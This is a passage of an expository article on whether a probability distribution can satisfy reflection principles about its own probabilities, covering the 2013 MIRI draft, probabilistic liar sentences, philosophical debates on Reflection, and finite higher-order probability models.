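# Whether a probability distribution can satisfy reflection principles about its own probabilities

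## Probabilities for statements about one's own probabilities

A reflection principle is a rule about how an agent's probabilities should fit with its opinions about those probabilities. For example, a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 can also assign a probability to the statement that her probability for rain exceeds 0.6. The natural answer is 1, since she has just put it at 0.7. But if an agent reasons in a formal language rich enough to describe the agent itself, the language contains sentences about their own probability, and for some of these the natural answer leads to a contradiction.

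The subject comes from mathematical logic, where the corresponding questions about truth and proof have well-known negative answers. Much of the work on the probabilistic version goes back to a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published after a workshop. The draft proves that some distribution satisfies one such principle. Stating this result and later ones requires some logic and a little probability theory.

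### Theories, completions and coherent distributions

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms in a formal language together with everything that follows from them. Examples are Peano arithmetic, which deals with the natural numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Neither settles every sentence in its language. If ZFC is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no size of infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers, so adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC gives a consistent theory. A *completion* of a theory is a consistent extension that settles every sentence in the language. One can build a completion by going through the sentences in turn and adding either the sentence or its negation whenever a sentence is still undecided.

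Theories of this kind have infinitely many completions. A *coherent distribution over a theory* spreads a total weight of 1 across them. The probability of a sentence φ, written P(φ), is the combined weight of the completions that contain φ. Every completion contains every theorem, so every theorem has probability 1.

Suppose the theory leaves two sentences A and B undecided, even when taken together. Its completions then fall into four groups, and a coherent distribution might weight them like this (the last column comes into use further on):

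| Completions containing | Weight | Value of X |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 | 10 |
| A and not-B | 0.3 | 4 |
| not-A and B | 0.2 | 0 |
| not-A and not-B | 0.1 | 0 |

Here P(A) = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and P(B) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

Coherence can also be defined by rules on the probabilities alone, without mentioning completions. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, a reader's commentary on the 2013 draft, gives the draft's rules: P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ) for any two sentences, tautologies get 1, and contradictions get 0. Readers of the commentary noticed that these rules do not guarantee that P(A and B) equals P(B and A). An assignment whose weights depend on which basic sentence comes first in the formula would satisfy all three. Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probability fixes this, and the rule about contradictions then follows from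 the other two.

With that repair the two definitions agree. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) recounts that Gaifman proved in 1964 that every coherent P corresponds to some weighting of the complete consistent extensions of the theory. To see why, we can build a completion at random. We list all the sentences of the language and go through them in order. Whenever a sentence is still undecided, we add it with its probability given everything added so far, and otherwise add its negation. In the example, we add A with probability 0.7. If we add A, we add B with probability 0.4/0.7, so the completion contains both with probability 0.4, as it should. The finished completion contains any sentence φ with probability exactly P(φ), so the procedure defines the weighting.

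A coherent distribution is an idealisation. *Inductive Coherence* compares it to the state of a reasoner who has thought forever, proved everything provable and refuted everything refutable. No computer program can produce a coherent distribution for a theory as strong as arithmetic.

### How a language can mention its own probabilities

Gödel numbering assigns a number to each string of symbols, including each sentence, much as a computer stores text as numbers. The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code number of the sentence φ. Facts about sentences, such as "this one follows from that one by a rule of inference", then become facts about numbers, which the language of arithmetic can express.

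Christiano and his co-authors add one new symbol to the language, a bold **P**, where **P**(⌜φ⌝) is meant to stand for the probability of φ. This symbol is distinct from the actual distribution P, a function defined outside the language that assigns a probability to every sentence, including those that contain **P**. If the language is only about natural numbers, it cannot directly name a real-valued probability, but a three-place relation can do the same job. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses one that is meant to hold of a, ⌜φ⌝ and b when the probability of φ lies strictly between the fractions a and b.

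The conditions so far do not require **P** to match P. Each completion settles every sentence of the enlarged language, including those about **P**, so it amounts to a hypothesis about what the distribution is, and that hypothesis may be wrong. The *Walkthrough* gives the extreme case of a coherent distribution that has P(φ) = 1 but assigns probability 0 to the sentence **P**(⌜φ⌝) = 1. A reflection principle is a further requirement, beyond coherence, that excludes such cases.

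Self-reference enters through the *diagonal lemma*. For any property f of numbers that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves

G ⇔ f(⌜G⌝).

So G holds exactly when its own code number has the property f. To construct G, let s(n) be the code of the sentence we get by writing the number n into the blank of the formula with code n. Arithmetic can express s because it is a mechanical operation on numbers. Let m be the code of the formula f(s(x)), where x is the blank, and let G be the sentence f(s(m)). By definition, s(m) is the code of the sentence we get by writing m into the formula with code m, and that sentence is G. So s(m) = ⌜G⌝, and G is equivalent to f(⌜G⌝).

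For the property "**P**(x) < 0.3", the lemma yields a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is below 0.3. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an English version: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a threshold of 50% and calls such sentences probabilistic versions of the liar paradox.

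An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign a probability to a *probabilistic liar*, such as a sentence G that is true exactly when the agent gives G a probability below 0.3. If the agent gives G a probability below 0.3, it is certain that G is true and should have given it 1. If it gives G a probability of 0.3 or more, it is certain that G is false and should have given it 0.

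A completion contains G exactly when it also contains **P**(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, so P(G) must equal the total weight of the completions that put **P**(⌜G⌝) below 0.3. This equation has a solution if the distribution spreads its weight over slightly different values of **P**(⌜G⌝). In that solution, P(G) = 0.3, with 0.3 of the weight on completions where **P**(⌜G⌝) is a tiny amount below 0.3 and 0.7 on completions where it is a tiny amount above. Yudkowsky describes this solution, with "tiny" meaning smaller than any positive fraction. The 2013 theorem shows that a single distribution can do this for every sentence of the language at once.

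These awkward sentences also make the problem nontrivial. A typo in an early version of the draft restricted the principle to sentences that do not contain **P**, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this made the theorem trivial, since a distribution with only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. Such a distribution no longer works once the principle covers sentences containing **P**, because the liar with threshold 0.5 can have neither 0 nor 1 as its probability. The proof in the draft did establish the theorem for the unrestricted principle.

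### Quantities, averages and mixtures

Some reflection principles concern averages, and for these it helps to speak of quantities as well as sentences. A *variable* of a theory is a formula φ(x) for which the theory proves that exactly one real number x satisfies the formula and that this number lies between two stated fractions. For example, the quantity X in the table is defined as "10 if A and B both hold, 4 if A holds without B, otherwise 0", so the theory proves that X has exactly one value, between 0 and 10, though it cannot prove which value it is.

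The *expectation* of a variable, written E[X], is the average of its values over the completions, weighted by the distribution:

E[X] = 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.2.

Without proved bounds on X, its average may not exist. A completion could contain "X > 1", "X > 2", "X > 3" and so on, so that no real number could be its value for X. Even if every completion gives X a value, the sum defining the average can diverge. For example, if the values 2, 4, 8, … have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, every term adds 1 to the sum.

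Probabilities are a special case of expectations. P(A), which is 0.7 in the example, is the expectation of the variable that equals 1 if A holds and 0 otherwise. One can also recover the expectation of any variable from the probabilities that it falls in each of many narrow intervals. A construction can therefore use whichever is more convenient, and some add a symbol **E** for expectation instead of **P** for probability.

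If the theory includes the statement that **P** takes values between 0 and 1, then **P**(⌜A⌝) is also a variable and has an expectation. Suppose half of the weight is on completions where **P**(⌜A⌝) = 0.6 and half is on completions where it is 0.8. The expected value of **P**(⌜A⌝) is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. This equals the actual P(A) in the example, even though **P**(⌜A⌝) is not 0.7 in any completion.

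A *mixture* is a weighted average of distributions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Take a distribution P₁ that gives A probability 0.9 and a distribution P₂ that gives it 0.1, and mix them with weights 3/4 and 1/4:

P(A) = 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.

Expectations mix in the same way. If X has expectation 6 under P₁ and 2 under P₂, its expectation under the mixture is 0.75 · 6 + 0.25 · 2 = 5. A mixture of coherent distributions is coherent, because mixing only redistributes weight among completions. A single completion is itself a coherent distribution, which gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. The easiest way to obtain a coherent distribution with some desired property is therefore often to add the property as extra axioms, check that the enlarged theory is consistent, and take any completion of it.

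Whether a given reflection principle survives mixing is a separate matter from whether coherence does, and a good deal turns on it.

### Tarski, Löb and the appeal of probability

In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no sufficiently expressive language can define its own truth. If one could, it would have a formula True(x) such that, for every sentence φ, True(⌜φ⌝) held exactly when φ did. Applying the diagonal lemma to "not True(x)" would then give a sentence G that holds exactly when True(⌜G⌝) fails, and therefore exactly when G fails, which is a contradiction.

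Logicians have had two standard replies. One is to build a tower of languages in which each defines truth for the language below it and none defines its own. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. The 2013 draft, as excerpted in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, objects to the second reply that the language has no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that besides the paradoxes, many ordinary properties of interest to anyone studying self-reference become undefined too. The draft proposes probability as a third option. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain its own subjective probability function, and the draft argues that little is lost, since most meaningful claims call for a probability between 0 and 1 anyway.

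The other motive comes from Löb's theorem. To prove its own soundness, a theory T would have to prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Martin Löb showed that T can prove this conditional only for those φ that it already proves. A theory that proved the conditional for every sentence would therefore prove 0 = 1, so a sound theory cannot prove its own soundness.

Yudkowsky presented this as an obstacle for a machine that builds its own successors. If such a machine acts only on what it can prove, it has to prove that a successor's conclusions will be true before handing over to it. Mathematical systems can only prove the soundness of weaker ones, so each successor would have to reason in a weaker system than its predecessor. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page ("tiling" describes an agent that reproduces itself in a repeating pattern) uses the term "Löbian obstacle" for the failure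 of trust between agents that share the same axioms.

It is less clear how much probability helps with the Löbian obstacle than in Tarski's case. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with remarking in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They add that Armstrong drew no positive result from this, and they sketch some basic ones for agents that maximise expected utility. The 2013 proof shows that a suitable distribution exists but gives no way to compute it. Yudkowsky wrote that the obstacle would stand until someone had a computable version and had worked through an example of a self-modifying agent using it.

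### Being right about oneself, and believing it

The first question is whether a distribution can be right about its own probabilities. The second is whether it can also give probability 1 to the statement that it is right.

An *outer principle* is a statement about the distribution P that mathematicians check from outside the language. An *inner principle* is a sentence in the language, written with the symbol **P**, to which the distribution assigns a probability. A distribution can satisfy an outer principle without assigning probability 1 to the corresponding inner one. For each sentence A of the language, it might assign probability 1 to particular facts about A's probability, such as that **P**(⌜A⌝) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and still assign less than 1 to the general sentence that covers all these facts.

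Conversely, a distribution can assign probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies the principle and still violate it. Let H be a distribution that satisfies the principle and gives A probability 0.2. Let P give A probability 0.7 but put all its weight on completions in which **P** behaves exactly like H. Then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P** satisfies the principle, but it also assigns probability 1 to the statement that **P**(A) is 0.2, when P(A) is actually 0.7.

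A probability distribution can satisfy the reflection principle of the 2013 draft, but it cannot also give probability 1 to the general statement that it does so. The *Walkthrough* reports that this would lead to a contradiction. Christiano then asked whether some weaker notion of reflection would allow a distribution to be coherent, to be reflective, and to give high probability to the statement that it is both. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* lists this question among its open problems.

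## Choosing which reflection principle to require

Christiano's question about a weaker notion of reflection leaves open which notion to try. The candidates differ in whose probabilities they concern and in how much uncertainty about those probabilities they allow. **P** and **E** still stand for the distribution's own present probabilities and expectations. **Q** stands for the probabilities of an expert, who may be another person or the agent's later self. The agent can be unsure of **Q**(A), so the value of **Q**(A) can differ from one possible world to another. The bar ∣ means "given".

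| Principle | Formula | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reflection | if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < **P**(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1, for rational a and b | Draw any open interval around P(φ). All the weight must put **P**(⌜φ⌝) inside it. |
| Expectation reflection | E[**E**(⌜φ⌝)] = E[φ] | Average the possible values of **E**(⌜φ⌝) by weight. The result must be E[φ]. |
| Double expectation | E[f(**E**)] = E[**E**(⌜f(**E**)⌝)], for continuous f | Make the same comparison, but only for quantities that are continuous functions of **E**. |
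| Conditional reflection, point form | P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = r) = r | Keep only the worlds where **Q**(A) is r. A must hold in a fraction r of their weight. |
| Conditional reflection, interval form | P(A ∣ **Q**(A) ∈ I) ∈ I | Keep only the worlds where **Q**(A) lies in I. The fraction where A holds must lie in I too. |
| Range | P(A) lies within the range of possible values of **Q**(A) | Compare P(A) with the lowest and highest values that have any weight. |

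The conditional formulas apply only where the condition has positive probability.

### Principles about one's present probabilities

Exact reflection, the principle in the 2013 draft, has to use open intervals. The liar G holds exactly when **P**(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, and its only workable probability is 0.3. With closed intervals, the interval from 0.3 to 1 would contain P(G), so all the weight would have to lie on completions where **P**(⌜G⌝) is at least 0.3. G fails in all of them, so P(G) would be zero rather than 0.3. An open interval around 0.3 extends to both sides of it, which leaves room for the tiny deviations that the solution needs.

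Expectation reflection lets the distribution be wrong about itself by any amount, as long as the errors cancel. The φ in the formula can be any variable or sentence. For the liar sentence G, the distribution can put weight 0.4 on completions where **P**(⌜G⌝) is 0.25 and weight 0.6 on completions where it is 0.5. G holds in exactly the first group, so P(G) = 0.4, and the average of **P**(⌜G⌝) is also 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4. So expectation reflection does not settle the probability of G, whereas exact reflection forces it to be 0.3.

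Christiano's double expectation property is narrower. Here f takes the whole function **E** and returns a number, and continuity means that small changes in **E** make only small changes in that number. The square of **E**(⌜φ⌝) is continuous, but a threshold such as "1 if **P**(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, otherwise 0" is not, because it jumps at 0.3. Expectation reflection implies the property whenever f(**E**) is a variable of the language, since the formula is then an instance of expectation reflection. But the property on its own constrains only what the distribution expects about **E**, so a further condition is needed to make those expectations match the actual values of **E**. For example, if f(**E**) is the expected value of "it will rain", both sides of the formula could be 0.2 while the distribution actually gives rain a probability of 0.6.

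These are all outer principles. The inner version of expectation reflection is the single sentence "for every variable x on which **E** is defined, **E**(⌜**E**(x)⌝) = **E**(x)." Whether a distribution that satisfies an outer principle can also give the inner version probability 1 depends on which outer principle it is.

Philosophers have also discussed a conditional principle about an agent's present probabilities. In the version in Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), an agent whose probability function is P should give A the probability P(A), conditional on her present function being P. Spohn points out that if A can be a statement about the agent's own probabilities, the principle requires her to be certain what those probabilities are. If A is "my present function is P", then the probability of A given that statement is 1, so the principle makes P(A) equal to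 1.

Spohn accepts this because he thinks a probability we are unaware of is no more ours than a pain we don't feel. Christensen (2007) called a principle of this kind "self-respect" and offered possible counterexamples. Spohn suspects that they are ambiguous because the agent making the judgment has information about her probabilities that those probabilities do not yet reflect. Expectation reflection avoids the dispute because it never requires this certainty.

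### Principles about an expert or a later self

The point form of conditional reflection is also called Miller's principle, after the philosopher David Miller. Bas van Fraassen applied it in 1984 to the agent's own future opinions and named it Reflection. In his version, **Q** is the agent's probability function at a later time. If she supposes that she will give rain probability 0.8 tomorrow, then on that supposition she should give it 0.8 today. Haim Gaifman read the formula more generally, as a definition of an expert. **Q** is an expert for an agent if her probabilities satisfy the formula.

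Brian Skyrms's interval form covers cases where **Q**(A) can take so many values that each one has probability 0. The two forms are equivalent if **Q**(A) has only finitely many possible values. The point form implies the interval form because an average of numbers in I is also in I. Conversely, if the interval form holds, we can shrink I around r until it contains no other possible value. The conditional probability must lie in every such interval, so it equals r.

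Spohn prefers a stronger condition that fixes the expert's entire probability function rather than only the expert's probability for A. Unlike the usual version, it also determines what probability to give A after learning the expert's probabilities for both A and B.

Huttegger (2013), in *In Defense of Reflection*, separates three principles for a later self:

- Range: the present probability of A lies in the interval spanned by any set of anticipated later probabilities that together have probability 1.
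- Expectation: the present probability of A is the expected value of the later one.
- Conditional: given that the later probability is r, the present probability is r.

In Huttegger's paper, "anticipated later probability" can mean either the probability the agent plans to adopt or the one she is certain she will adopt given how the world turns out. Both describe her later probability as she sees it now, so all three principles constrain only her present opinions. One can check whether she satisfies the principles without waiting to see what she later believes.

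In infinite spaces, Huttegger writes the conditional principle as **Q**(A) = P(A ∣ **Q**(A)), which must hold with probability 1. Probability theorists call this the martingale property. A gambler's fortune in a series of fair bets also has this property, since the expected fortune after the next bet equals the current fortune.

Why accept it? One of Huttegger's arguments is about accuracy. Suppose the agent expects to end up at 0.4 or 0.8 for A, with even odds, but A is true in 60% of the weight in both cases. Measure inaccuracy by the squared distance between her probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. Her expected inaccuracy is 0.28 whether she lands on 0.4 or on 0.8:

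0.6 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28, and 0.6 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28.

If she replaced both numbers with 0.6, her expected squared error would fall to 0.24. She needs no new information to do this, since she is only assigning different numbers to outcomes she already distinguishes. Huttegger proves more generally that a later estimate that violates the conditional principle never has the least expected squared error among those the agent could form from the same distinctions. The comparison uses the agent's present probabilities, so it will persuade only someone who trusts them.

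### Which principles imply which

Exact reflection implies expectation reflection for sentences. Let p = P(φ). For any positive margin ε, P puts all its weight on completions where **P**(⌜φ⌝) lies between p − ε and p + ε, so the average of **P**(⌜φ⌝) lies within ε of p. Since this holds for every ε, the average is p.

Conditional reflection also implies the expectation principle. If **Q**(A) has possible values r₁, r₂, …, the law of total probability splits P(A) into cases:

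P(A) = Σ P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = rᵢ) × P(**Q**(A) = rᵢ) = Σ rᵢ × P(**Q**(A) = rᵢ) = E[**Q**(A)].

The second step uses the principle to replace each conditional probability with rᵢ. If there are infinitely many values, one can divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal pieces and apply the interval form to each. The two sides then differ by at most 1/n for every n, so they are equal. The expectation principle also implies the range principle, because an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers averaged.

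The converses of the first two implications are false, as a small finite model shows below. The table shows how much each principle permits for an ordinary sentence φ with P(φ) = 0.6. In the table, "the value" is the probability of φ according to **P** or **Q**, whichever the principle concerns.

| Weight on the possible values | Exact | Conditional | Expectation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on 0.6 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
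| Half on 0.4 and half on 0.8, with φ true in 40% of the first half and 80% of the second | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Half on 0.4 and half on 0.8, with φ true in 60% of each | no | no | yes | yes |
| 0.1 on 0.4 and 0.9 on 0.8 | no | no | no | yes |

In the first row, exact reflection also allows tiny deviations from 0.6, like the deviations from 0.3 that the liar sentence required. The last row violates the expectation principle because its average, 0.76, is too high, though 0.6 is still between the two values.

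Spohn gives a condition under which one can get from expectation back to the conditional principle: every probability function the expert might have must be certain that it is the expert's function. The trick is to apply the expectation principle to the compound statement "A holds, and the expert's function is q". Any candidate other than q gives this statement probability 0, because it is certain that the expert's function is something else. So only q contributes to the average, and

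P(A and the function is q) = q(A) × P(the function is q).

Dividing by the last factor gives the conditional principle. The proof needs the expectation principle to hold for statements about the expert's probabilities as well as statements about the weather.

Conditional reflection is stricter than expectation reflection and more relaxed than exact reflection, but no distribution over all the sentences of a self-referential language can satisfy it. Let G hold exactly when **Q**(⌜G⌝) < 0.3. If **Q**(⌜G⌝) is 0.2, G is true, so its conditional probability is 1, not 0.2. If **Q**(⌜G⌝) is 0.5, G is false, so its conditional probability is 0. Every other value fails in the same way. The interval form also fails, because at least one of the conditions "below 0.3" and "0.3 or more" has positive probability, and G has probability 1 given the first and 0 given the second. The same argument applies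 whether **Q** belongs to an expert, a later self or the present agent.

An exactly reflective distribution comes as close as any can to satisfying the interval form in full, because it satisfies it for every open interval that does not end at P(φ). If such an interval contains P(φ), the condition has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. If it does not, the condition has probability 0 and there is nothing to check. For the liar sentence G, the interval form fails only at an interval such as 0 to 0.3, which ends at P(G).

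Spohn's principles avoid this problem because they cover only what Spohn calls worldly propositions, which are about external, empirical matters and not about anyone's probabilities. Spohn adds that mathematical knowledge is a different topic and that these methods do not suit it. So it is reasonable to require conditional reflection of a forecaster who defers to a better-informed colleague about the weather. But someone building a distribution over every sentence of arithmetic, extended with a symbol for the distribution's own probabilities, has to choose between exact and expectation reflection or restrict which sentences the distribution covers.

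### Foreseen irrationality and forgetting

Van Fraassen's argument for Reflection is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she gives rain on Sunday a probability of 0.6 on the assumption that tomorrow she will put it at 0.8, and thinks there is an even chance that she will. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, spells out the bets, and with these numbers a bookmaker's gains in dollars are as follows:

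| Bookmaker's bet | She moves to 0.8, rain | She moves to 0.8, no rain | She does not move to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, on rain, cancelled unless she moves to 0.8 | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Today, against her moving to 0.8 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Tomorrow, against rain, only if she has moved to 0.8 | −0.20 | +0.80 | no bet |
| Total | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

A similar set of bets supports conditionalization, the rule that on learning E one should adopt one's earlier probabilities given E. This similarity is a problem because obeying Reflection looks absurd in some cases. According to Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, some philosophers conclude that something is wrong with all Dutch book arguments that spread bets over time, while others look for a relevant difference between Reflection and conditionalization.

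Briggs collects the cases, including one from David Christensen in which you are certain that you will take a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Reflection requires you to be 99% confident now that you will be able to fly. In William Talbott's case, you are eating spaghetti and know that by a certain later date you will have forgotten it and will remember only that you eat spaghetti at 10% of your dinners. Reflection requires you to assign a probability of 0.1 to the claim that you are eating spaghetti now, even though it is in front of you.

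Replacing the conditional principle with the weaker expectation or range principle does not help here, because you are certain what your later probability will be. The average and the range both reduce to that number, so all three of Huttegger's principles wrongly require you to adopt it now.

In a case from Patrick Maher, the expectation principle holds but the conditional principle fails. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and you know he will make you certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, the right probability for heads is 0.95, because there is a 0.9 chance that he knows and a 0.05 chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. You will assign 1 instead, which violates the conditional principle. But you are equally likely to end up at 1 or 0, so your expected future probability for heads is 0.5, the same as your present one. You foresee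 a mistake either way, but the mistakes cancel in the average, so satisfying the expectation principle is weak evidence that an agent trusts her later judgement.

Briggs responds to these cases by restricting the principle. Qualified Reflection requires the conditional formula only of an agent who is certain that she will update by conditionalization and that whatever she then takes as evidence will be true. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present probabilities and that exactly one of her possible bodies of evidence will turn out to be what she learns. The restricted principle then follows from the probability rules. Each body of evidence that would bring her probability for A to r already gives A a conditional probability of r today, so their disjunction does too. LSQ violates one or other of the two certainty conditions, depending on how the drug works, and forgetting violates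 the first.

Some cases that feel like exceptions to Reflection are not exempt under the restriction. Luc Bovens imagines a small-town scientist who believes she has made a great discovery but knows that such discoveries are usually discredited within three months, for good reasons. Briggs holds that if the scientist expects true, non-misleading evidence, she has to obey Reflection and lower her confidence now.

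Few people are certain that they will update perfectly, so Briggs adds a second formula, Distorted Reflection: P(A ∣ **Q**(A) = r) = r − D, where D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. For Persi, D is 0.05. For LSQ, if no possible evidence could justify the belief and taking the drug has no bearing on whether you can fly, D fully offsets the 0.99 and your present opinion is unchanged. The formula is a method of calculation, which Briggs compares to Bayes's theorem. Every coherent distribution satisfies it wherever D is defined, because D equals r minus the left-hand side. Saying that an agent satisfies Distorted Reflection therefore adds nothing to saying that she is coherent.

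In response to the sure-loss argument for Reflection, Briggs distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. An agent who violates conditionalization has inconsistent opinions over time, whereas an agent who violates Reflection suspects that she will, and she may be right. Huttegger similarly treats the Dutch book as a diagnosis. Ulysses violates Reflection because he expects the Sirens' song to corrupt his judgement. The bets correctly show that he does not regard the coming change as rational, but they do not give him a reason to change his mind now. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger 2024) makes the link between reflection and learning exact by showing that a shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can be modelled as conditioning if and only if a general form of reflection connects them.

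Other restrictions have much the same effect. Spohn applies Reflection only to changes that the agent herself judges to be favourable. After an unfavourable change, such as forgetting, she should instead defer to her earlier self. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) keeps the deference to the later self, but says you should believe what you expect she would believe if she still had all the evidence you have now. This handles the spaghetti case but not LSQ, where the later self's judgement is at fault and more evidence would not repair it.

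The objection applies to principles about **Q** when **Q** stands for a later self or for any expert whose judgement or memory one has reason to doubt. Exact reflection and expectation reflection about **P** avoid it because they compare a distribution with the probabilities it assigns to statements about itself at a single time, so no time passes in which one could take a drug or forget a dinner. But if one reads **P** as the output of a later stage of the same reasoning, the principle is only as plausible as the assumption that the later stage retains the information from the earlier one and that the reasoning from it is good.

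## Building and testing reflection in a finite model

If there are only finitely many possible worlds, each reflection principle becomes a condition that one can check by hand on a table of numbers. A theorem of Haim Gaifman's characterizes exactly the distributions that satisfy conditional reflection. It also shows why averaging distributions preserves some reflection principles but not exact reflection.

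### Worlds, a prior and a kernel

*A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman 2016), which first appeared in 1986, set out a framework of higher-order probability spaces. A different version with the same title followed in 1988, and later authors cite the 1988 version for the results below.

A finite space has worlds numbered from 1 to n, and an event is any set of worlds. The *prior* P assigns each world a weight. The *kernel* K is a table with one row per world. Row x lists the probabilities the expert assigns to the worlds when x is the actual world, so each row adds up to 1.

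The kernel turns statements about the expert into events. Let K(x, A) be the expert's probability for A in world x, which is the sum of the entries in row x for the worlds in A. The statement **Q**(A) = r is the set of worlds x where K(x, A) = r. Gaifman started instead with a rule that assigns an event to every statement of the form "the expert's probability for A lies in this interval". According to *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020), he showed that any such rule obeying five simple axioms comes from a kernel. The economist John Harsanyi had used the same device in the 1960s to model players who are unsure of one another's beliefs, but Gaifman did not know this, according to *Bayesianism without learning* (Samet 1999).

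Here is a small example, in which it rains in world 1 and stays dry in world 2, and the expert is a weather forecaster:

| Actual world | Prior weight | Forecaster's probability for world 1 | Forecaster's probability for world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (rain) | 2/3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 (dry) | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

### Expectation reflection as stationarity

The expectation principle requires P(A) to equal the average of K(x, A) over the worlds x, weighted by P. Both sides add up over the worlds in A, so it is enough to check single worlds:

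P(y) = Σ P(x) × K(x, y), for every world y.

In matrix notation this is PK = P, where P is a row vector. The prior in the example satisfies this equation, since world 1 gets 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for world 2.

A distribution with this property is a *stationary* distribution of the kernel. The name comes from Markov chains, processes that jump at random from state to state. If K(x, y) is the chance of jumping from x to y, a jump leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. Samet (1996), in *Looking Backwards, Looking Inwards*, calls a stationary distribution an invariant prior.

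A program for this check has to put the vector on the correct side of K. *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* points out a serious typo in Gaifman's 1988 paper, which has the equation the wrong way round, as KP = P with P as a column. Since every row of K adds up to 1, the uniform distribution satisfies that equation for any kernel. In the rain example, the prior (1/2, 1/2) would therefore pass the check, although the average forecast for rain under that prior is 0.6.

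Every finite kernel K has at least one stationary distribution. For any starting distribution v, the average of the first n terms of v, vK, vK², … converges to one as n grows. Applying K to this average replaces the term v with vKⁿ, which changes the probabilities by at most 2/n summed over all states, so K leaves the limit unchanged. Hence for any expert, however inaccurate, some prior satisfies the expectation principle.

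Samet gives an example in which the prior is stationary even though the expert always favors the wrong world. There are two worlds, and the rows are (1/3, 2/3) in world 1 and (2/3, 1/3) in world 2. The stationary prior is (1/2, 1/2). The expert gives world 2 a probability of 2/3 only when world 1 is actual, so the prior probability of world 2, given that the expert assigns it 2/3, is 0.

### How the conditional test can fail

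The rain example fails the conditional test too. The forecaster says 0.8 only in world 1, where it rains, so

P(rain ∣ **Q**(rain) = 0.8) = 1.

Similarly, the probability of rain given a forecast of 0.4 is 0. The forecaster is not confident enough, since anyone who knows the kernel can infer the weather from the forecast with certainty. Persi the magician made you too confident instead, and those errors also cancelled on average.

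No prior satisfies conditional reflection with this forecaster. Conditional reflection implies the expectation principle, so the prior must be stationary. If it gives rain probability p, then p = 0.8p + 0.4(1 − p). The only solution is p = 2/3, and that prior fails conditional reflection.

The earlier assignment for the liar sentence G, which satisfied the expectation principle, is also a two-world model. G holds only in world 1, the prior is (0.4, 0.6), and the rows are (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5). The model fails the conditional test in the same way, because G has probability 1 given that the row assigns it probability 0.25.

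One can detect these failures by squaring the kernel. The entry of K² for x and y is the sum of K(x, z) × K(z, y) over all worlds z. This is what the expert in world x expects the expert's own probability for y to be. For the rainy-day forecaster and rain it is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, and the full comparison is:

| Actual world | Row of K | Row of K² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (rain) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.72, 0.28) |
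| 2 (dry) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.56, 0.44) |

So a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.8 expects the forecast for rain to be 0.72. The matrix does not equal its own square, so it is not *idempotent*.

### Testing one event at a time is not enough

Miller's principle concerns one event at a time. The following kernel, whose three worlds have equal prior weight, satisfies it for every event. The example is Gaifman's, and *Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* repeats it.

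| Actual world | Expert on world 1 | Expert on world 2 | Expert on world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The expert gives world 1 a probability of 0.5 in worlds 1 and 3. Given that the expert assigns this probability, world 1 has probability 0.5, as reflection requires. The expert rules out world 1 only in world 2, so given that the expert rules it out, world 1 has probability 0, which also satisfies reflection. The other events work in the same way. But if we learn two of the expert's probabilities together, 0.5 for world 1 and 0.5 for world 2, only world 1 fits both, so its probability becomes 1 instead of 0.5.

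Gaifman's axiom (VI) rules this out. It requires

P(A ∣ **Q**(A) ∈ I and C) ∈ I

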